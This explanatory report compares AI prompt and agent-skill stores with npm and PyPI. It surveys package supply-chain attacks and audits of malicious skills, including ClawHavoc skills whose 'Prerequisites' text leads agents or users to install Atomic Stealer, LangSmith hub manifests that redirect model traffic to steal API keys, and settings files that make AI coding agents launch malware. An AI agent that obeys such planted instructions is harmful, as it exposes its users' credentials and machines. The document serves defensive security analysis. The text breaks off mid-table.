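# Vetting public stores of AI system prompts with the security controls of npm and PyPI

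## What do a package registry and a prompt store each deliver?

A package registry is a public service from which programs download reusable code by name and version. The best known are npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python. Almost anyone can publish on them, and attackers have used this for years to spread malicious code. The registries have responded with publisher checks, naming rules, automated scanning, signatures and takedowns.

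In the past few years, public catalogues have also appeared for prompts, which are written instructions that a language model follows. Some of these prompt stores offer only text. Others supply folders of instructions and scripts to agents, which are models that can use tools, for example to read files, run commands or send messages. Researchers have found malicious entries in prompt stores too, so the registries' controls are an obvious choice to borrow. How well they would suit prompt stores depends on what each service delivers, so this section follows two developers through the same task.

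### Installing a package

Suppose a developer needs a JavaScript library that handles dates. She searches npm, picks a package (a named bundle of code files) and types `npm install` followed by its name. So far, only the name determines what she will get, and other people can register names that look much like a famous one.

The npm client, the program on her computer that downloads packages, then chooses a version. Authors number their releases, and a project usually specifies a range, such as any 2.x release from 2.1 upward. The package's maintainers, the account holders who may publish new releases, can therefore affect her project by publishing 2.2, which falls within her range. So can anybody who has stolen a maintainer's password or access token. None of them can replace an existing release, because npm doesn't allow a second upload under the same version number.

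Most packages need other packages, called dependencies, which often have dependencies of their own, so a single command can install code from dozens of maintainers the developer has never heard of. The client records the exact version of each package in a lock file, along with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the package file's bytes. A later install from the same lock file fails if those bytes have changed.

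A package may also include an install script, a command that its author sets to run during installation. npm has traditionally run these scripts automatically, with all the permissions of the user installing the package. The rest of the code runs only when the user's application calls it. It may well download more code at that point, but the line that does the downloading is in the files on the user's disk, where a patient reviewer can find it.

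### Pulling a prompt

The other developer is building a customer-service chatbot and wants a system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's messages and set how a model behaves. He looks in the public hub of LangSmith, a product of the software company LangChain, where he can search by name, author, description, use case or model. On its *Manage prompts* documentation page, LangChain calls the entries "user-generated and unverified" and says it does not review them. A stranger can publish a prompt there about as easily as a package on npm.

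A developer's code requests a prompt by its author's handle and the prompt's name. According to LangChain's *Manage prompts programmatically*, the request can also include a commit hash, which fixes one saved state of the prompt, or a tag, a label such as `production` that points to one saved state until someone moves it. Without either, the code gets the latest version. Movable tags are useful inside a company because the team can change the prompt without touching the code, but when a stranger owns the prompt, the stranger can change it the same way.

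Prompt changes can also arrive quickly. By default, LangChain's client keeps up to 100 pulled prompts in memory, treats a copy as stale after five minutes, checks for stale copies every 60 seconds and refreshes them in the background. If the chatbot requests the latest version each time a customer writes, it will follow the author's new instructions a few minutes after the author saves them. A new npm release normally reaches an application only when somebody runs an install.

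What arrives is a prompt manifest, a structured file that can hold model settings and other configuration beside the text. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2582* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, concerns what LangChain's client did with that file. The client did not treat it as inert data. It built the software objects that the manifest named, with settings of the author's choosing, and one possible setting is the address of the server that receives the application's model requests. A hostile author could put his own server there and read the traffic, possibly including the developer's credentials. (In 2024 the security firm Noma found much the same hole in the hub's web interface, as The Hacker News reported.)

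LangChain has since made its client refuse public prompts unless the developer switches on an option whose name begins with "dangerously". It now tells developers to treat a prompt's contents as "executable configuration rather than plain text". It also advises them to pin outside prompts to one exact commit and to review the contents even if they trust the account.

The application then sends the text to a model along with the customer's message, and at this step the prompt resembles an npm package less. A JavaScript engine executes a package's code according to a published standard, but no standard determines how a model replies to a prompt and the rest of the conversation. Even if the stored prompt stays the same, the reply can change when the customer words a question differently or the company that runs the model switches to a new one.

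### Five kinds of prompt store

The simplest prompt store delivers text for the user to copy. PromptBase sellers mostly charge between $2.99 and $9.99 for a prompt, according to *6 Best AI Prompt Marketplaces (Compared)* (Dubey, 2026). FlowGPT is a community library that visitors can browse for free, and AIPRM is a browser extension that puts a prompt library inside ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Users can read a prompt before pasting it into a chat, and a seller's later edits do not reach the pasted copy.

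Some hubs, such as LangSmith's, deliver a manifest directly to an application, and no person has to look at it. LangChain opened its hub in September 2023 with only prompt templates and planned to add agents later.

OpenAI's GPT Store lists custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that run on somebody else's instructions, in categories such as writing and programming. It ranks them by number of conversations, according to *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025). Users receive replies but never the prompt. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that a custom GPT runs on a server, so it lacks the direct route into the user's own computer that a locally installed prompt can have. But an outside reviewer cannot simply open the instructions and read them.

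Skill registries distribute agent skills. A skill is a folder that an agent loads, containing a file of instructions for it to follow (SKILL.md) and sometimes scripts. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and that several dozen agent products have since adopted it. Skill registries include skillsmp.com, skills.sh and ClawHub, which serves the open-source agent OpenClaw.

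Installing a skill just means copying the folder to where the agent looks for it. What follows is less simple, and Li and colleagues set out the order of events:

1. At startup, the name and description of every installed skill go into the agent's system prompt.
2. When the model judges that a description fits the user's request, the agent reads the whole of SKILL.md.
3. If the instructions mention further files, the agent reads those as needed. If they call for a script, the agent runs it and gets back only the output. The model never sees the script's source.

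A skill is a system prompt delivered in parts, sometimes with programs attached. The text is usually short. *Inside the Skill Market* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found an average of 2,078 tokens, or word fragments, across 11,497 skills for software engineering. That is perhaps 1,500 words, which a reviewer could read in a few minutes.

People other than a skill's authors can alter it. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 listings from ClawHub and skillsmp.com and found that 2,871 declared a dependency, of which 2,830 left at least one dependency without a fixed version. Where that dependency is an ordinary package, its maintainers can also change what the skill does. Li and colleagues point out that a user's approval attaches to the skill's identity, so it still applies after someone edits the text of an installed skill.

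The last kind is model repositories such as Hugging Face, which distribute models for people to run themselves. A model built for conversation usually comes with a chat template, a small program that assembles the system prompt and messages into the text the model reads. The template runs on every exchange and can add wording of its own, so someone who downloads the model may also be taking a stranger's prompt, though they probably don't think of it that way.

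Counts are available for some of these stores:

| Store | What it lists | Entries | Date of count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptBase | Text to copy | About 330,000 | October 2026 | Dubey, from a competitor's review |
| AIPRM | Text to copy | Over 5,400 | November 2026 | Dubey |
| GPT Store | Hosted assistants | 755,297 | Before 2026 | Shen and colleagues, cited by Liu and colleagues |
| ClawHub | Skills | 68,096 | July 2026 | Xiong and Zhang |
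| skillsmp.com | Skills | 73,193 | January 2026 | Liu and colleagues |
| skills.rest | Skills | 25,187 | January 2026 | Liu and colleagues |

The ClawHub figure is the most reliable because *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) crawled the whole registry. It held 33,399 listings in March and 65,175 in late June, after which growth slowed. The January figures for the other two skill registries are probably far too low by now; an earlier crawl of skillsmp.com, in December 2025, found only 15,082 skills. PromptBase blocks automated checks, so its number is second-hand, but it is at least consistent with the figure of over 310,000 in an undated product listing, G2's *Prompbase*. LangChain's documentation gives no count of public prompts. Hugging Face holds millions of models, but that figure does not count chat templates.

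Larger totals for skills warrant some suspicion. Cao and colleagues ran 110 search terms through four marketplaces and collected 775,790 results, but only 29,416 remained after they removed repeats within each marketplace. Neither number is the size of a store. Pandey and colleagues report a more useful total from another study, which counted 238,180 unique skills across three platforms and GitHub by March 2026.

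### Stores that hold the files and stores that point to them

npm can do a good deal about a bad package because npm has the package. The same is true of PromptBase, LangSmith's hub, the GPT Store and Hugging Face, all of which host what they list. Skill registries are split.

ClawHub hosts the skill files itself. OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works* lists what each record contains, including an owner, the published versions with their files, and the scan and moderation status. Uploads pass through ClawHub's own servers, so it can intervene at several points. It sets a minimum age for publishers' GitHub accounts, according to the registry's overview page, OpenClaw's *ClawHub*. Automated checks can keep a release out of the public catalogue, and moderators can hide an entry or ban its owner. The client also writes the installed version of each skill to a lock file, an idea plainly taken from package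 managers.

By contrast, skillsmp.com and skills.rest mainly index skills hosted elsewhere. They crawl public GitHub repositories and collect a description of each skill they find, but the files stay in the author's repository. Such a store can scan the files, attach a warning and drop the entry from its search results. It cannot close the author's GitHub account, delete the repository or stop the author from editing the file after the scan. Unless it keeps its own copy, it has no earlier version to offer. skills.sh started out on the same model, with a command that fetches a skill from its author's repository.

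Listings in this arrangement go stale. Of 13,564 software-engineering skills that Cao and colleagues had gathered from their four marketplaces, 2,067 (about 15%) belonged to repositories that no longer existed. A deleted repository is harmless enough in itself, but a store that hasn't detected a deletion may not detect an edit either.

A store that indexes skills can still vet them. Pandey and colleagues note that skillsmp.com's documentation says it scans skills at install time, which is late enough to catch an edit made after listing. They found no documented requirement that skills be reviewed before publication on ClawHub, and they did not test either store's controls. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues reported that neither skillsmp.com nor skills.rest enforced any vetting, so the install-time scan may be a recent addition.

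### Which part of a skill does the harm

Most of the evidence about malicious prompts comes from skill registries. A skill can carry scripts as well as text, so a study that counts malicious skills may be counting ordinary malware stored alongside a SKILL.md file. Liu and colleagues distinguish attacks in the bundled code from attacks in the written instructions. Their opening example is a code attack, in which a calculator skill included a Python file that gave an attacker control of the user's machine. A scanner built for packages might catch that file, but this would be poor evidence that anyone can catch a malicious paragraph in a prompt on PromptBase.

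Measurements of what skills can do need the same care. Xiong and Zhang found "privilege evidence", meaning signs that a skill calls for powers such as network or file access, in 85.06% of the ClawHub skills they could read. Almost all of it came from matching patterns in the text, and a web address was enough to count as a sign of network access. Pandey and colleagues had a model read each complete folder and inferred that half of their listings could run shell commands. When they ran the skills in an isolated test environment, they saw a shell command in about one in twelve, although a single session exercises only a little of what a skill can do.

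The other half of that sample may be more relevant to prompts in general. Of the 6,309 listings, 3,128 scored zero on a zero-to-ten scale of how much a skill exposes its user to risk. Pandey and colleagues describe these as style guides, reference material and other prose, which makes them the closest thing in a skill registry to an ordinary system prompt. But the scale rates what a skill can reach through the agent, so prose that only led the model to give bad advice could also score zero.

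## How have attackers used npm and PyPI?

An attacker can spread malware through a package registry by publishing a new package and getting people to install it, or by adding malicious code to a package they already use. Most malware on PyPI still arrives as new packages, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). But the largest attacks since 2025 have used packages that developers had good reason to trust.

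### Lookalike names

Typosquatting means publishing under a name that people easily mistake for a well-known one. For his 2016 bachelor's thesis at the University of Hamburg, Nikolai Tschacher tested how well this works by uploading more than 200 packages to PyPI, npm and RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language. When installed, his harmless code reported to a university server and told the user about the mistake. Over several months he received reports from 17,289 different internet addresses, and on at least 43.6% of them the code had run with administrator rights. One of his most successful names, `urllib2`, was the exact name of a module that came with Python, so it had no entry on PyPI and anybody could register it.

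Criminals used the same method. In July 2017 an npm user called hacktask published about 40 packages with names such as `crossenv`, a near-copy of the popular `cross-env`. The fake loaded the real package, so it worked as expected, but its install script also sent the developer's environment variables, which often include passwords and access tokens, to the attacker's server. `crossenv` stayed on npm for nearly two weeks, until a developer complained about it on Twitter. npm estimated that at most 50 people had installed it, since most recorded downloads came from mirror sites that copy every package automatically.

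Malicious packages can last far longer than that. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes MALFEX, a campaign in which attackers had published eight malicious npm packages since August 2023.

### Private names on a public registry

Dependency confusion, which the security researcher Alex Birsan described in February 2021, works even if nobody mistypes a package name. Many companies write packages for internal use and keep them on a private registry. Birsan found the names of such packages in files that companies had accidentally exposed, including in the code of public web pages. He published packages with the same names and higher version numbers on npm, PyPI and RubyGems. Some companies' installers checked both the private and public registries and installed his packages because they had the higher version numbers.

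Birsan's packages sent him only enough information to identify each machine, such as its name and the current user. They ran inside more than 35 organizations, including Apple, Microsoft and PayPal, and he collected over $130,000 from companies that pay for reports of security holes.

### A project handed to a stranger

In 2018 Dominic Tarr maintained `event-stream`, an npm package with roughly two million downloads a week that he no longer used. A stranger with the username right9ctrl emailed him and offered to take over, and Tarr gave him the publishing rights. In September the new maintainer added a small dependency called `flatmap-stream`, which was harmless at first. A new version of it, released in October, contained an encrypted payload.

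The payload's decryption key was the description of the application the developer was building. Only the description of Copay, a bitcoin wallet, worked. In every other project the decryption failed and nothing happened. Inside Copay, the code looked for wallets with large balances and stole their keys. A student uncovered the attack in late November after looking into an odd warning about an outdated encryption function. A reviewer who installed `event-stream` in a test project and watched it run would probably have seen nothing wrong.

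### Stolen accounts

Attackers who want an established package often steal its maintainer's login. In September 2025, a developer known as Qix lost his npm account to a phishing email that tricked him into resetting his two-factor authentication, the extra proof of identity npm asks for at login. Field Effect's *Developer Identity Used as Entry Point for npm Supply Chain Attack* (2025) traces the email to npmjs.help, an imitation of npm's site registered four days before the attack was discovered. The attacker then put malware into 18 of Qix's packages, which together had over 2.5 billion weekly downloads, according to Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks*.

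The attack on `axios` in March 2026 took more preparation. `axios` is a library for making web requests, and its two release lines typically have over 100 million and 83 million downloads a week. About two weeks before the attack, somebody posing as the founder of a real company contacted the lead maintainer. *Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes the maintainer's account of what followed. He joined a Slack workspace with the company's branding and what he now presumes were fake profiles of its staff. He then joined a Microsoft Teams meeting that several people seemed to be attending, where he saw a message that something on his system was out of date. He installed the missing item, which gave the attacker remote control of his computer.

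At 00:21 UTC on March 31 the attacker published an `axios` release with one extra dependency, `plain-crypto-js`, which had first appeared on npm the day before. Its install script downloaded a backdoor for Windows, macOS or Linux, then tried to delete itself and replace the package's configuration file with a clean copy. Outsiders detected the malware within about 40 minutes, and some posted warnings on the project's GitHub page, which the attacker deleted using the maintainer's account. Another member of the project pointed out the deletions and contacted npm, which removed the releases at 03:15. *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) attributes the attack to a financially motivated group with links to North Korea.

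Investigators can't always tell how an attacker gained access. Snyk lists three malicious releases of `node-ipc` from May 14, 2026. The package's last legitimate release was 21 months earlier. Someone may have re-registered the expired domain of a maintainer's email address and used it to recover the account, but Snyk treats this as an unproven lead.

### The Shai-Hulud worm

On September 14, 2025, six days after the news about Qix, GitHub, which owns npm, learned of an attack that spread by itself. The worm goes by the name Shai-Hulud, after the giant sandworms in the novel *Dune*. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* and an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), together give the sequence:

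1. The attacker got into maintainers' accounts and published new releases of popular packages with an install script added.
2. When another developer installed one of these releases, the script searched that developer's machine for secrets, including npm tokens, GitHub tokens and keys to cloud services.
3. The malware sent the secrets to a server under the attacker's control. It also uploaded them to a public GitHub repository named Shai-Hulud, where anybody could read them.
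4. It logged in to npm as the developer it had just robbed, added its code to that developer's other packages and published new releases of them.

Anyone who installed one of the new releases started the cycle again. The attacker needed only a few accounts at the start, and the worm collected the rest. GitHub removed more than 500 compromised packages and had npm reject any upload that contained known traces of the malware, which stopped the worm from republishing itself. GitHub wrote that the worm could have caused "an endless stream of attacks" if the company and the maintainers had not acted quickly.

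A new version of the malware appeared in November, and GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) describes some of the changes. Infected releases raised only the last part of the version number, so they looked like routine fixes. The malware changed its behavior when it detected that it was on a build server, a machine that tests and packages software automatically, and it could destroy data. BeyondMachines lists packages from Zapier, PostHog, Postman and AsyncAPI among those affected. GitHub warned that attackers who hold back some stolen tokens can start a new campaign weeks or months later, even after the infected packages are cleaned up.

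### Attacks through build systems in 2026

Many projects now publish releases through an automated service such as GitHub Actions, which tests each change and can upload the result to a registry. The service needs permission to publish, and in 2026 attackers targeted that permission.

The March campaign on PyPI began in Trivy, a security scanner that many projects run during their builds. According to Akamai, a group called TeamPCP exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's GitHub repository to steal an access token, then used the token about three weeks later. Datadog Security Labs reports that the campaign reached several other targets, including npm, before it reached PyPI on March 24. The compromised Trivy exposed a publishing token, which the attackers used to release malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library for connecting applications to language models. Three days later, they released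 malicious versions of `telnyx`, a telephony library.

PyPI quarantined the LiteLLM releases 2 hours and 32 minutes after the first upload, and by then they had over 119,000 downloads. PyPI put the library's usual traffic at about 1,700 installations a minute and estimated that 40–50% of installations had fetched whichever version was latest.

The attack on TanStack, a family of libraries for web applications, required no stolen password or token to start. The full postmortem by TanStack's Tanner Linsley, reposted as traeai's *Postmortem*, explains how it worked. On May 11 the attacker submitted a pull request, a proposed change that any outsider can make. One of the project's automatic checks built the proposed code to measure its size, which ran the attacker's program on TanStack's build service. That program planted altered files in a cache of downloaded components that the release process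 also used. The attacker then emptied the pull request and closed it.

Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated change, and the release process started. It loaded the altered files, which read a short-lived publishing token from the build machine's memory and uploaded malicious releases directly to npm. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) counts 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, published within about six minutes. An outside researcher raised the alarm roughly 20 minutes later. TanStack had no alerts of its own and admitted that the attack might have gone unnoticed for much longer if the malware hadn't broken the project's tests, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026).

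The TanStack malware was also a worm, descended from Shai-Hulud. By the end of the day, Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had recorded 373 malicious versions across 169 npm packages, plus some on PyPI. One of the companies the worm reached was Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the intruders stayed within the company's GitHub environment and did not get into customers' production systems.

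On May 12 somebody published the worm's source code, so anyone could reuse it. Unit 42 warned against attributing later attacks to TeamPCP just because the code matched. A week later an attacker used one compromised npm account to publish 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in about an hour, most of them connected with the charting project @antv. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) reports that attackers gained access to a GitHub account through a malicious code editor extension and altered 32 packages at the end of May. Red Hat found no compromised versions in its products.

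AsyncAPI, which makes tools for describing software interfaces, published an account of the attack on it in July. The attacker flooded one of its repositories with junk pull requests to hide a malicious one. That pull request exploited the same kind of automatic check as in the TanStack attack and stole an administrative bot's credential. A volunteer had already proposed a fix for this hole, but nobody had merged it. The team found the malicious pull request at 06:09 UTC but did not revoke the bot's credential until 08:40, and in the meantime the attacker used it to push malicious code into two repositories. The project's release process then published five malicious versions to npm. The worm had already compromised one of the packages, `@asyncapi/specs`, in November.

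The largest attack of the summer hit `keyv` and `cacheable`, two groups of caching libraries, on August 4. Few developers install `keyv` on purpose, but many have it because the popular code checker ESLint depends on it through two other packages. *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026) reports that the attacker took over the maintainer's account and that the worm spread from about ten packages to several hundred within hours.

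This version could also run without anyone installing the package. The attacker added settings files to the source repository that made a code editor or an AI coding agent start the malware as soon as someone opened the folder. Marinho points out that the victims could include a security engineer who downloaded the repository to investigate the attack. The malware also checked every 60 seconds whether the stolen GitHub token still worked and, if it did not, ran commands the attacker had supplied. Revoking stolen tokens, the usual first step in a cleanup, would therefore trigger those commands. According to Unit 42, the command in the May version deleted the user's home directory.

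*Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that a known Shai-Hulud payload got past npm's malware scanning in September and appeared in four releases. *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* ("One worm seized npm and PyPI at the same time"; Antipov, 2026) describes a worm that spread through both registries later that month and ran when developers used the infected code, not when they installed it.

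| Date in 2026 | Target | How the attackers got in | Malicious releases | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 24 | LiteLLM | Token exposed through Trivy | Two versions | PyPI, Datadog Security Labs |
| March 31 | `axios` | Maintainer's computer | Two versions | Larsen and colleagues |
| May 11 | TanStack, then others | Build system | 373 versions of 169 npm packages | Unit 42 |
| May 19 | @antv and others | npm account | 639 versions of 323 packages | Unit 42 |
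| May 29 | Red Hat | GitHub account | 32 packages | Red Hat |
| July 14 | AsyncAPI | Build system | Five versions of four packages | AsyncAPI |
| August 4 | `keyv`, then others | Maintainer's account | Over 2,000 versions of more than 440 packages | Marinho |

### Measuring the problem

Academic researchers first studied attacks that had already been caught. Marc Ohm and colleagues (2020), in *Backstabber's Knife Collection*, gathered 174 malicious packages from npm, PyPI and RubyGems, dating from November 2015 to November 2019, and analyzed them by hand. Of these, 61% imitated the name of another package and 56% ran their malicious code on installation. On average, a package had been available for 209 days before anyone publicly reported it. The sample excludes undetected attacks, so the true average may have been longer.

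Ruian Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages*, searched for undiscovered malicious packages on npm, PyPI and RubyGems. They automatically checked the metadata, code and behavior of more than a million packages, then inspected the suspicious ones themselves. They reported 339 new malicious packages, and the registries confirmed and removed 278. Three had more than 100,000 downloads each. But 291 of the 339 came from RubyGems, with 41 from npm and only seven from PyPI.

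Guo and colleagues (2023) collected 4,669 malicious package files for *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code in PyPI Ecosystem*. They found that 74.81% of the malicious packages got into users' projects through source installation, in which Python runs the package's own setup script. This percentage doesn't measure how many people installed the packages.

The studies describe a slower kind of attack than most of those in 2026. The malicious releases of LiteLLM, `axios` and AsyncAPI were all gone within about four and a half hours. But many people watch popular packages, and less prominent malware can still go unnoticed for years, as the MALFEX packages did.

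### Why the counts mislead

Published totals of malicious packages can include a great deal of spam. In November 2025 Amazon's security researchers reported more than 150,000 malicious npm packages from a single campaign. The spammers had mass-produced them to collect a cryptocurrency reward meant for open-source developers, and the packages stole nothing from the people who installed them. Tests also inflate the totals. Tschacher's and Birsan's test packages sent the two researchers data from other people's machines, so a count based on behavior alone would include those packages.

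Sources also differ in whether they count packages or versions. GitHub and CISA both say the September 2025 worm affected over 500 packages, while Briefly gives 195 packages and over 500 malicious versions. The GitHub and CISA figures most likely refer to versions too.

Sources disagree even more about the `keyv` attack. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, calls the worm ChainDrop and counts 400 packages. CSA Singapore's government advisory, *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026), calls it Shai-Hulud and counts over 1,300 package versions. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reports the same number as packages. Chainguard's *The keyv and cacheable npm Supply Chain Attack* found that trackers' counts ranged from roughly 400 to over 2,200 "packages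 and artifacts". Some of the difference arose because the worm was still spreading while people counted.

Download figures also need careful interpretation. The two billion monthly downloads cited in reports on `keyv` are the normal traffic of the affected packages, and the malicious versions were available for only a small part of a month. Download counts for the malicious release itself are more informative, when a registry publishes them. By that measure, LiteLLM alone had about three times as many downloads in two and a half hours as the eight MALFEX packages had in three years. Neither count equals the number of victims, because mirrors and build servers also download packages.

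### The weakness behind each method

Typosquatting and dependency confusion exploit package names. The genuine package is unchanged, and its maintainer may never learn of the attack. In typosquatting, the victim mistakenly requests a package whose name resembles the genuine one. In dependency confusion, the two packages have the same name, and the installer's rule for choosing between them selects the attacker's.

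The attacks on `event-stream`, Qix and `axios` used accounts that had permission to publish trusted packages. Users keep trusting a package because of its history, even after someone else gains the right to publish it. Better passwords would not have prevented the `event-stream` attack, because the new maintainer had received publishing rights legitimately.

At TanStack and AsyncAPI, attackers exploited the build system. They got a trusted machine to run an outsider's code, and the releases that followed carried valid provenance attestations, which are signed statements of which source and build process produced a file. The Shai-Hulud worm stole accounts, and the worms descended from it also hijacked build systems.

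Once an attacker has a malicious package on the registry, code that runs on installation helps the attack spread quickly, because packages are installed on developers' computers and build servers, where the credentials for publishing other packages are likely to be. npm is now turning install scripts off by default, but AsyncAPI's malware ran without one, as soon as an application loaded the library.

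## How much malicious content has been found in prompt stores?

Audits of skill registries in 2026 classed from about 0.16% to 12% of entries as malicious. Most of these entries led users or their agents to install ordinary malware. The auditors found far fewer skills that did harm through their instructions alone, and hardly anyone has checked the stores that deliver only text.

### Two security holes in LangSmith's hub

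The known problems closest to plain prompts are in LangSmith's hub, and both involve the settings that travel with a prompt. The security firm Noma called the first one AgentSmith and made it public in June 2025. The hub let publishers route a prompt's model requests through a server of their choice, so that they could test the prompt on different models. The Hacker News (2025) describes how an attacker could have abused this:

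1. The attacker sets up an agent that sends its requests through the attacker's own server, then shares it on the hub.
2. A user finds the agent, clicks "Try It" and types a message.
3. The attacker's server receives the message, any uploaded files and the user's OpenAI API key, the credential that lets a customer's software use OpenAI's models at the customer's expense.

A user who copied the agent into a company workspace also copied the server setting, so the leak would continue. *Vulnerability in Public Repository Could Enable Hijacked LLM Responses* (Alger, 2025) reports that Noma also showed that the attacker could impersonate the model. The prompt's wording could be entirely harmless, so a reviewer who read only the prompt would have found nothing.

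Noma told LangChain about the flaw on October 29, 2024, and LangChain fixed it on November 6. The hub now warns users who copy an agent with a custom server setting. Hackread's *AgentSmith Flaw in LangSmith's Prompt Hub Exposed User API Keys, Data* reports no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

The second hole, CVE-2026-45134, was the flaw in LangChain's client that let a prompt manifest configure the program that pulled it. It became public in May 2026. According to OSV's *LangSmith SDK* (2026), a program that requests a prompt by name alone gets one from the developer's own organization, while a request in the form `owner/name` can fetch a stranger's. The client handled both the same way, so a stranger's settings took effect just as a colleague's would. If the developer had switched on a certain option, the manifest could also read the program's environment variables, where developers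 often keep passwords. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45134* (2026) rates the flaw 7.1 out of 10.

According to OSV, the client has blocked public prompts by default since version 0.8.0 for Python and 0.6.0 for JavaScript. Developers can opt in to using them, but they still have to judge a stranger's "executable configuration" for themselves. The block doesn't apply to prompts from the developer's own organization, which an attacker could alter with a stolen key.

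The advisory describes what an attacker could do but mentions no actual attack. The public record on LangSmith's hub therefore includes two serious vulnerabilities but no known malicious prompts.

### Fake prerequisites on ClawHub

Real attacks appeared on ClawHub in late January 2026. OpenSourceMalware, which reported the first campaign, dates the campaign's earliest skill to January 27. Its researchers found their first malicious skill within a few minutes of looking. Many of the payloads were in plain text in the first paragraph of SKILL.md.

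The security company Koi (2026) then audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, or 11.9%. Its researcher Oren Yomtov worked with his own OpenClaw agent and validated every finding. Koi attributed 335 of the malicious skills to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

A ClawHavoc skill might pose as a YouTube summarizer or a cryptocurrency wallet tracker. Its professional-looking documentation had a "Prerequisites" section that listed another program as required. That program was the malware, so the skill's own folder did not need to contain any. Windows users got a link to a password-protected archive that antivirus software couldn't scan. Mac users got a link to a web page with a command to paste into the terminal. That command downloaded Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month to steal saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency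 wallets.

Three of the other six skills used a fake login tool in much the same way. Two others were search tools for the betting site Polymarket, with a backdoor about 180 lines into apparently working code. The last posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's credentials file to an outside address.

By February 16, Koi had found 824 malicious skills, but ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700, so the share had fallen to about 7.7%. Two later papers put the share at roughly 20%. *SkillGate* (2026) cites 1,184 malicious packages and *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites over 800, which would imply registries of about 5,900 and 4,000 skills, respectively. The 20% figure may come from dividing a later count of malicious skills by an earlier size of the registry. Unit 42 also cites an estimate by the security firm Bitdefender that about 17% of the skills it analyzed from the platform's first few weeks contained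 malicious payloads.

### Two audits that arrived at 1.9%

Researchers at Snyk studied ClawHub at almost the same time as Koi and reported far fewer malicious skills. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) scanned 3,984 skills that ClawHub had hosted at some point up to February 3. They used fixed rules and language models to flag suspicious skills, then reviewed those by hand and confirmed 76 as malicious.

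They did not have time to review everything they had flagged, so the 76 are best read as a minimum. This may also explain most of the gap. Their detector for suspicious downloads alone flagged 10.9% of ClawHub's skills, or roughly 430, which is more than Koi's entire list.

*ClawdPwned*, an audit presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, checked 2,556 skills against a standard list of security risks for language-model applications. It classed 49 as "likely malicious", or 1.9%, the same rate Snyk found. The match is probably a coincidence, since "likely malicious" is a looser standard than a confirmed payload. One of the 49, `buy-anything`, collects full credit card details and makes purchases on its own, which could be theft or just a reckless way to build a shopping assistant.

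The abstract's breakdown of attack methods is hard to use. It reports disclosure of sensitive information in 92.4% of the malicious skills, but no whole number out of 49 gives that percentage, so the breakdown must have some other base.

### Running the suspects

Liu and colleagues set a stricter test and applied it to different stores. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from skillsmp.com and skills.rest, then narrowed them down in three steps:

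1. They searched scripts and instructions for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that collects passwords, and had a language model look for manipulative instructions. This left 4,287 skills.
2. They ran each of these in an isolated environment for up to 60 seconds, with fake credentials as bait. In 762 cases they saw something suspicious, such as a connection to an undocumented site.
3. Two researchers independently examined the code and activity logs of all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious.

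The rate of malicious skills was 0.16%. A single actor produced 85 of the 157 malicious skills (54.1%), each impersonating a different brand. The 85 skills shared a template that included a promise never to transmit the user's credentials and installed software from the attacker's server.

The stores later removed all 157, which suggests that few were false alarms. The number of missed cases is much less certain. Liu and colleagues reviewed a tenth of the 4,130 suspected skills they had not confirmed as malicious, and judged that 93.2% of them contained hidden triggers that the one-minute test had not set off. If all of those were malicious and the sample was typical, the total would be about 4,000 skills, or 4% of the collection.

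But according to the same study, most of the 605 skills that behaved suspiciously and still failed the final review were harmless, such as password managers and security testing tools. The two findings are hard to reconcile. The true rate in these stores was probably above 0.16%, but we can't tell from the study by how much.

### Counts from later in 2026

The largest count comes from the antivirus company ESET (2026), which analyzed 900,000 skills from popular repositories between March and May. It classed over 3,000 as malicious, about 0.33%, and 25,000 as suspicious. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that ESET was blocking about 600 as malicious at the start of the reporting period. The catalogs were also growing quickly, so the share of skills that were malicious did not necessarily rise fivefold along with the number.

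*MalSkills* (2026) found malicious skills in all seven registries it covered, some of which already ran their own security checks. Its detector flagged 620 skills, and manual review confirmed 400 of them, so more than a third of the flags were wrong or unproven. These counts exclude any malicious skills the detector missed.

| Source | Store | Date in 2026 | Malicious skills | Rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
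| Koi | ClawHub | Early February | 341 of 2,857 | 11.9% | Researcher validated each finding |
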